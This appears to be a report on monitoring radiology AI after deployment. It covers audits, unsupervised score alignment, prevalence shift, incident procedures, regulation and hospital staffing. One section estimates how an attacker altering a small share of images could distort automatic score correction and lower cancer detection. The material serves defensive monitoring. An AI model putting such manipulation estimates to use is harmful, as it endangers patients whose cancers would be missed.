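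Hospitals can check directly for missed findings by auditing unflagged cases. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays that software has called normal, since nobody else would look at them. Random audits require a lot of reading when disease is rare. In the worked example, 10 of the 8,920 unflagged patients have the disease, so a radiologist would read about 890 images for each miss. To detect the fall in sensitivity to 78%, radiologists would have to read about 5,900 unflagged images. A hospital that audited 5% of its unflagged images would take nearly two years to read that many.

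Auditing the cases just below the threshold is more efficient than auditing a random sample. About six of the ten misses are among the 1,160 or so unflagged patients with the highest scores. But this audit would miss a cancer whose score an attacker had pushed far below the threshold, so a hospital worried about manipulation should also audit a small random sample of unflagged patients.

A second model can check every case with little extra staff time. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) compared a detector of bleeding in the skull with a separate group of models on 2,919 studies. The comparison needs only the product's final answer, so a hospital can use it even if the supplier does not reveal how the product works. The researchers used agreement among the models to judge how much confidence to place in the answer,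 and suggested different actions for different levels of confidence. Like an ensemble, this check is weaker against perturbations that transfer between models and against convincing forgeries.

Hospitals can also compare the software with radiologists' reports. This works best when the radiologist hasn't seen the software's answer, as in London. Otherwise, agreement may rise because radiologists have started to copy the software. At one of the two sites in Luis and colleagues' study, the fitted trend in agreement rose from about 71% in the first reading session to 83% in the tenth. A hospital that treated agreement as accuracy would have recorded an improvement. Without independent diagnoses, the researchers could not tell whether the readers had become too trusting or had learned when the software was right. No individual reader's change was large enough to trigger an alarm.

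### Aligning scores without labels

Once monitoring has detected a shift, a hospital can reset the threshold by hand, as the London services did, or let software correct the scores. Roschewitz and colleagues designed a method called unsupervised prediction alignment for the second option. "Unsupervised" means that it doesn't need to know which patients have the disease. It works in four steps:

1. Run the model on a reference set, such as the images used to choose the threshold, and record the distribution of scores.
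2. Run it on recent images from the new scanner and record that distribution.
3. Match the two distributions by rank, so that a score higher than 90% of recent scores becomes the score that was higher than 90% of reference scores.
4. Convert every new score in this way, then apply the original threshold.

If the 90th percentile of scores was 0.30 on the old scanner and is 0.52 on the new one, a patient who scores 0.52 on the new scanner gets a corrected score of 0.30. The method preserves the order of patients, so it can't change the AUC. If a system only flags patients or leaves them unflagged, the method has much the same effect as moving the threshold until the flag rate matches the reference.

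Correcting the scores instead of the threshold roughly preserves what a given score means, which matters if clinicians see the score or use it to estimate a patient's risk. Roschewitz and colleagues measured the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed rates of cancer. The gap was 0.13 on the reference images. On images from a new scanner, it was 0.29 before alignment and 0.14 after.

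They set the original threshold so that sensitivity equalled specificity, then tested the method on mammograms from three other makers' scanners.

| Scanner | Youden index before | Youden index after |
|---|---|---|
| IMS Giotto | 0.295 | 0.651 |
| Siemens | 0.599 | 0.594 |
| GE | 0.644 | 0.640 |

The Youden index rose very sharply on the first scanner but didn't improve on the other two, although alignment did bring sensitivity and specificity closer together, as intended. The index changes little when one rate rises modestly and the other falls by a similar amount. In the worked example, raising every score by 0.2 moves sensitivity to 93% and specificity to 86% but lowers the index only from 0.80 to 0.79.

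Alignment required only about 250 recent cases to correct the mammography scores, and 500 gave stable results with a reference set of 1,000. In simulations of a new scanner and of a software update that sharpened images, Roschewitz and colleagues refitted the correction each week to the previous two weeks' cases. They treated each scanner separately, so an update to one didn't affect the others. Kheiron, which developed Mia, is the first affiliation on the paper, but the tests used a simpler model that the researchers trained themselves.

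#### When the patients have changed

The method assumes that disease is about as common among the new patients as in the reference set. This is reasonable for a screening programme that replaces a scanner, but not for a hospital in an epidemic. Suppose prevalence in the worked example rises from 1% to 10% and the scanner stays the same. The flag rate should rise to 18%, but alignment would push it back to 10.8%. Sensitivity would fall from 90% to about 77%, so the system would miss about 230 of every 1,000 patients with the disease instead of 100.

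Roschewitz and colleagues warn against automatic correction when the cause of a shift is unclear. They recommend also monitoring patients' characteristics, and suggest waiting a few days before applying a correction so that someone can check for other causes. If a hospital knows the new prevalence, it can choose a reference set that matches it.

A hospital that has true outcomes for some recent patients can correct for prevalence directly. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift (2026)* uses a simple version, which adds the same number to the log-odds of every prediction so that the average prediction equals the observed share of patients with the disease. This also preserves the ranking of patients by predicted risk. But the hospital has to wait for outcomes, and the outcome in the paper's example is whether an event occurred within two years,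 so the correction can't help in the first weeks after a change.

#### Could altered inputs mislead the correction?

Roschewitz and colleagues tested the method on new scanners, different tissue stains and a software update, but not on deliberate manipulation. The method's design suggests that an attacker could distort its adjustments by changing enough inputs. If an attacker altered 5% of all images in the worked example, all from healthy patients, so that they got very high scores, alignment would offset the extra flags by lowering the other patients' scores. Sensitivity would fall from 90% to about 83%.

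If a scanner handles 250 patients a week and the software uses two weeks of scores, an attacker would need to alter only 25 images to reach 5%. Altering 1% of images would lower sensitivity by only about one percentage point. An attacker could instead add many very low scores, which would make the software raise everyone else's scores and produce more false alarms.

An automatic correction can also make a two-sided attack worse. In the worked example, that attack raises the flag rate to 22.3%, and a harmless-looking rise in all scores raises it to 22.5%, so the hospital can't distinguish the two problems from the flag rate alone. Raising the threshold by 0.5 corrects the rise in all scores, but after the attack it increases missed findings from 22 to 39 out of 100.

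A cap on each correction would limit the damage. The software could fit the correction only to images with a verified origin, and a person could approve any large change. None of these measures would protect a patient whose image somebody had altered, because alignment doesn't change how patients rank by score, and a hidden cancer would stay near the bottom of that ranking.

#### Estimating sensitivity without diagnoses

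Later work tries to estimate error rates from unlabelled data. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas, Roschewitz and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool called MOVAL. It is based on the idea that the expected number of errors can be estimated from a well-calibrated model's probabilities. If the probabilities of disease add up to 9 among flagged patients and to 1 among the rest, about 9 of 10 diseased patients have been flagged, so the estimated sensitivity is 90%.

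Models are often overconfident, especially about the more common class, so MOVAL first uses labelled images from the original site to adjust the probabilities for each class separately. Across six tasks and 6,572 test settings, it reduced the estimation error by 43% for real-world classification and by more than half for segmentation (outlining structures in an image).

This is useful for acquisition shifts, the main target of the work. It is a weak defence against attacks, because a perturbation can make a model confidently wrong, and the tool would count that answer as probably right. With any method that works only from unlabelled scores, the estimate will also hardly change if an attack affects so few patients that the distribution of scores hardly changes. *Adapting to Shifting Correlations with Unlabeled Data Calibration (2024)* also adjusts predictions at new sites without labels,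 correcting for changes in how disease is related to patients' other characteristics, but its method is meant to improve prediction, not to detect manipulation.

### What to do when an alarm sounds

An alarm shows that something has changed, not what changed or whether it matters. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* recommends that hospitals name somebody responsible for monitoring and agree "stop rules" in advance. Without them, staff may argue about whether to switch off the software while it continues to affect patients. A reasonable procedure would be:

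1. The IT and imaging teams check where recent inputs came from, whether the files' signatures are valid, and whether a scanner, its software or the patient mix has changed. They save the original files and logs.
2. The senior clinician responsible for the service decides whether to return to human reading while the investigation continues.
3. The investigators compare affected and unaffected cases by scanner, clinic and date, rerun the reference cases, and have radiologists read a sample without the software's answers.
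4. The hospital and the manufacturer agree on a remedy. They reset the threshold only if the software still ranks patients well.
5. They test the new setting on cases that they didn't use to choose it, and the clinician approves its return to use.
6. The hospital reports the problem to the manufacturer and, where necessary, to the regulator. It also decides which patients to contact.

If the alarm suggests missed findings, the clinician shouldn't wait for the first step to finish before taking the second. Going back to human reading may increase waiting times, and readers will miss some cancers that the software would have flagged. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* therefore also lists milder responses, such as restricting the software's use, and bases the choice on the level of risk. For instance, a hospital could stop using the software on one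 scanner.

The hospital may also need to recheck patients it has already cleared. Suppose it discovers that the scores of patients with cancer have been 0.5 too low for 50 days. Rereading the images that scored up to 0.5 below the threshold would mean checking about 1,170 patients, or about as many as the hospital sees in six days. That seems a reasonable workload for finding 12 cancers.

A new threshold also makes the old accuracy figures out of date. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* recommends reassessing the performance claim whenever a threshold changes. On the hospital platform described in *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform (2026)*, each model has a label listing its accuracy, known failures and last revalidation date. The platform won't show clinicians a model's results if the model has no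 label.

### What the rules require after a product is on sale

In the United States, a manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Under FDA guidance finalized in December 2024, the plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assesses their risks. The changes can be automatic, so a plan could allow score alignment up to a fixed limit, provided each correction passes a test. Roschewitz and colleagues expect that manufacturers would have to agree on such arrangements with regulators and include human oversight.

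American reporting rules fit sudden failures better than gradual drift. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, but they can choose whether to report malfunctions. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how to detect drift, but the request created no new duties.

EU device law requires manufacturers to collect data on their products for as long as they are in use and to report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. Manufacturers must also report a statistically significant increase in less serious incidents if it could change the balance of benefit and risk. This second requirement is well suited to catching a shifted operating point, but a manufacturer can't calculate the incident rate unless hospitals record and send the figures.

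The EU's AI Act will also require organizations that use high-risk systems to monitor how those systems work and to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Six months is long enough to investigate a jump in the flag rate, but not a cancer discovered two years after the software missed it.

Like the EU's rules, Great Britain's regulations on monitoring devices after sale, which took effect in June 2025, require manufacturers to run a surveillance system and report serious incidents and harmful trends. In both places, most of the legal duties fall on the manufacturer, although hospitals have most of the evidence.

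Guidance for hospitals is mostly voluntary. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published guidance that recommends continued monitoring and confidential reporting of safety problems. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (Chow, Lee and Wu, 2025) describes other schemes, including an American College of Radiology registry for monitoring AI performance. A British registry records where hospitals use AI but, when Chow, Lee and Wu wrote, did not record how well it worked. They also cite a statement by several radiology societies that prefers continuous monitoring and sets yearly re-evaluation as the minimum, although a yearly check would have left the London thresholds wrong for months.

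### Do hospitals have the staff and data?

The available surveys suggest that many hospitals don't monitor AI software after deployment. Chow and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which 58% of 185 respondents were not checking the software's accuracy against radiologists' diagnoses. They also interviewed 16 radiologists in Europe and the United States in 2024. The most common form of monitoring was comparing the software's answers with past reports by hand, and statistical methods were much less common. The radiologists mainly complained that they lacked resources and were unsure how to monitor so many different products.

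These findings are a few years old, and most of the projects the radiologists described were not yet fully in use. But the interviews probably give too favourable a picture of radiology as a whole, because Chow and colleagues deliberately chose people with an interest in AI.

*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how a dedicated team at the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 algorithms that together run more than 10,000 times a week. Automatic alerts report technical failures every day. Each week, staff examine control charts and distribution tests, and they get an alert when a new scanner model appears. A yearly review includes the opinions of the people who use each algorithm.

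The faults they describe were mostly technical rather than diagnostic. Two algorithms stopped receiving images, one because somebody had changed the description that the scanner attached to the images. Activity on another rose suddenly because a new user had misunderstood the screen. These faults are worth finding, since software that isn't running can't flag patients. But most of the 17 algorithms measure or process images instead of flagging disease, so the Mayo results provide little evidence of how quickly a hospital would notice a fall in sensitivity. The clinic didn't begin monitoring in earnest until spring 2024, more than four years after it started using its first algorithm.

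Even a working monitoring system can delete data before they are needed. Luis and colleagues' platform kept raw monitoring data for 30 days. It had deleted the second hospital group's data by the time the researchers came to collect them, so the researchers could analyse scores and image quality at only one site. A hospital with the same retention period would have the same problem if it investigated a missed cancer a year later.

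Small hospitals also have too few patients to detect a fall in sensitivity quickly. A hospital that reads scans from 20 patients a day instead of 200 would need 500 days, plus follow-up, to detect the fall from 90% to 78%. It could get an answer sooner by pooling its results with those of other hospitals that use the same product, and some of the radiologists Chow and colleagues interviewed favoured regional networks. But pooled figures can hide a fault that affects only one hospital's scanner. Each hospital would still need to monitor the flag rate on each of its own scanners, and use the network to count missed findings, which it can't do quickly enough alone.
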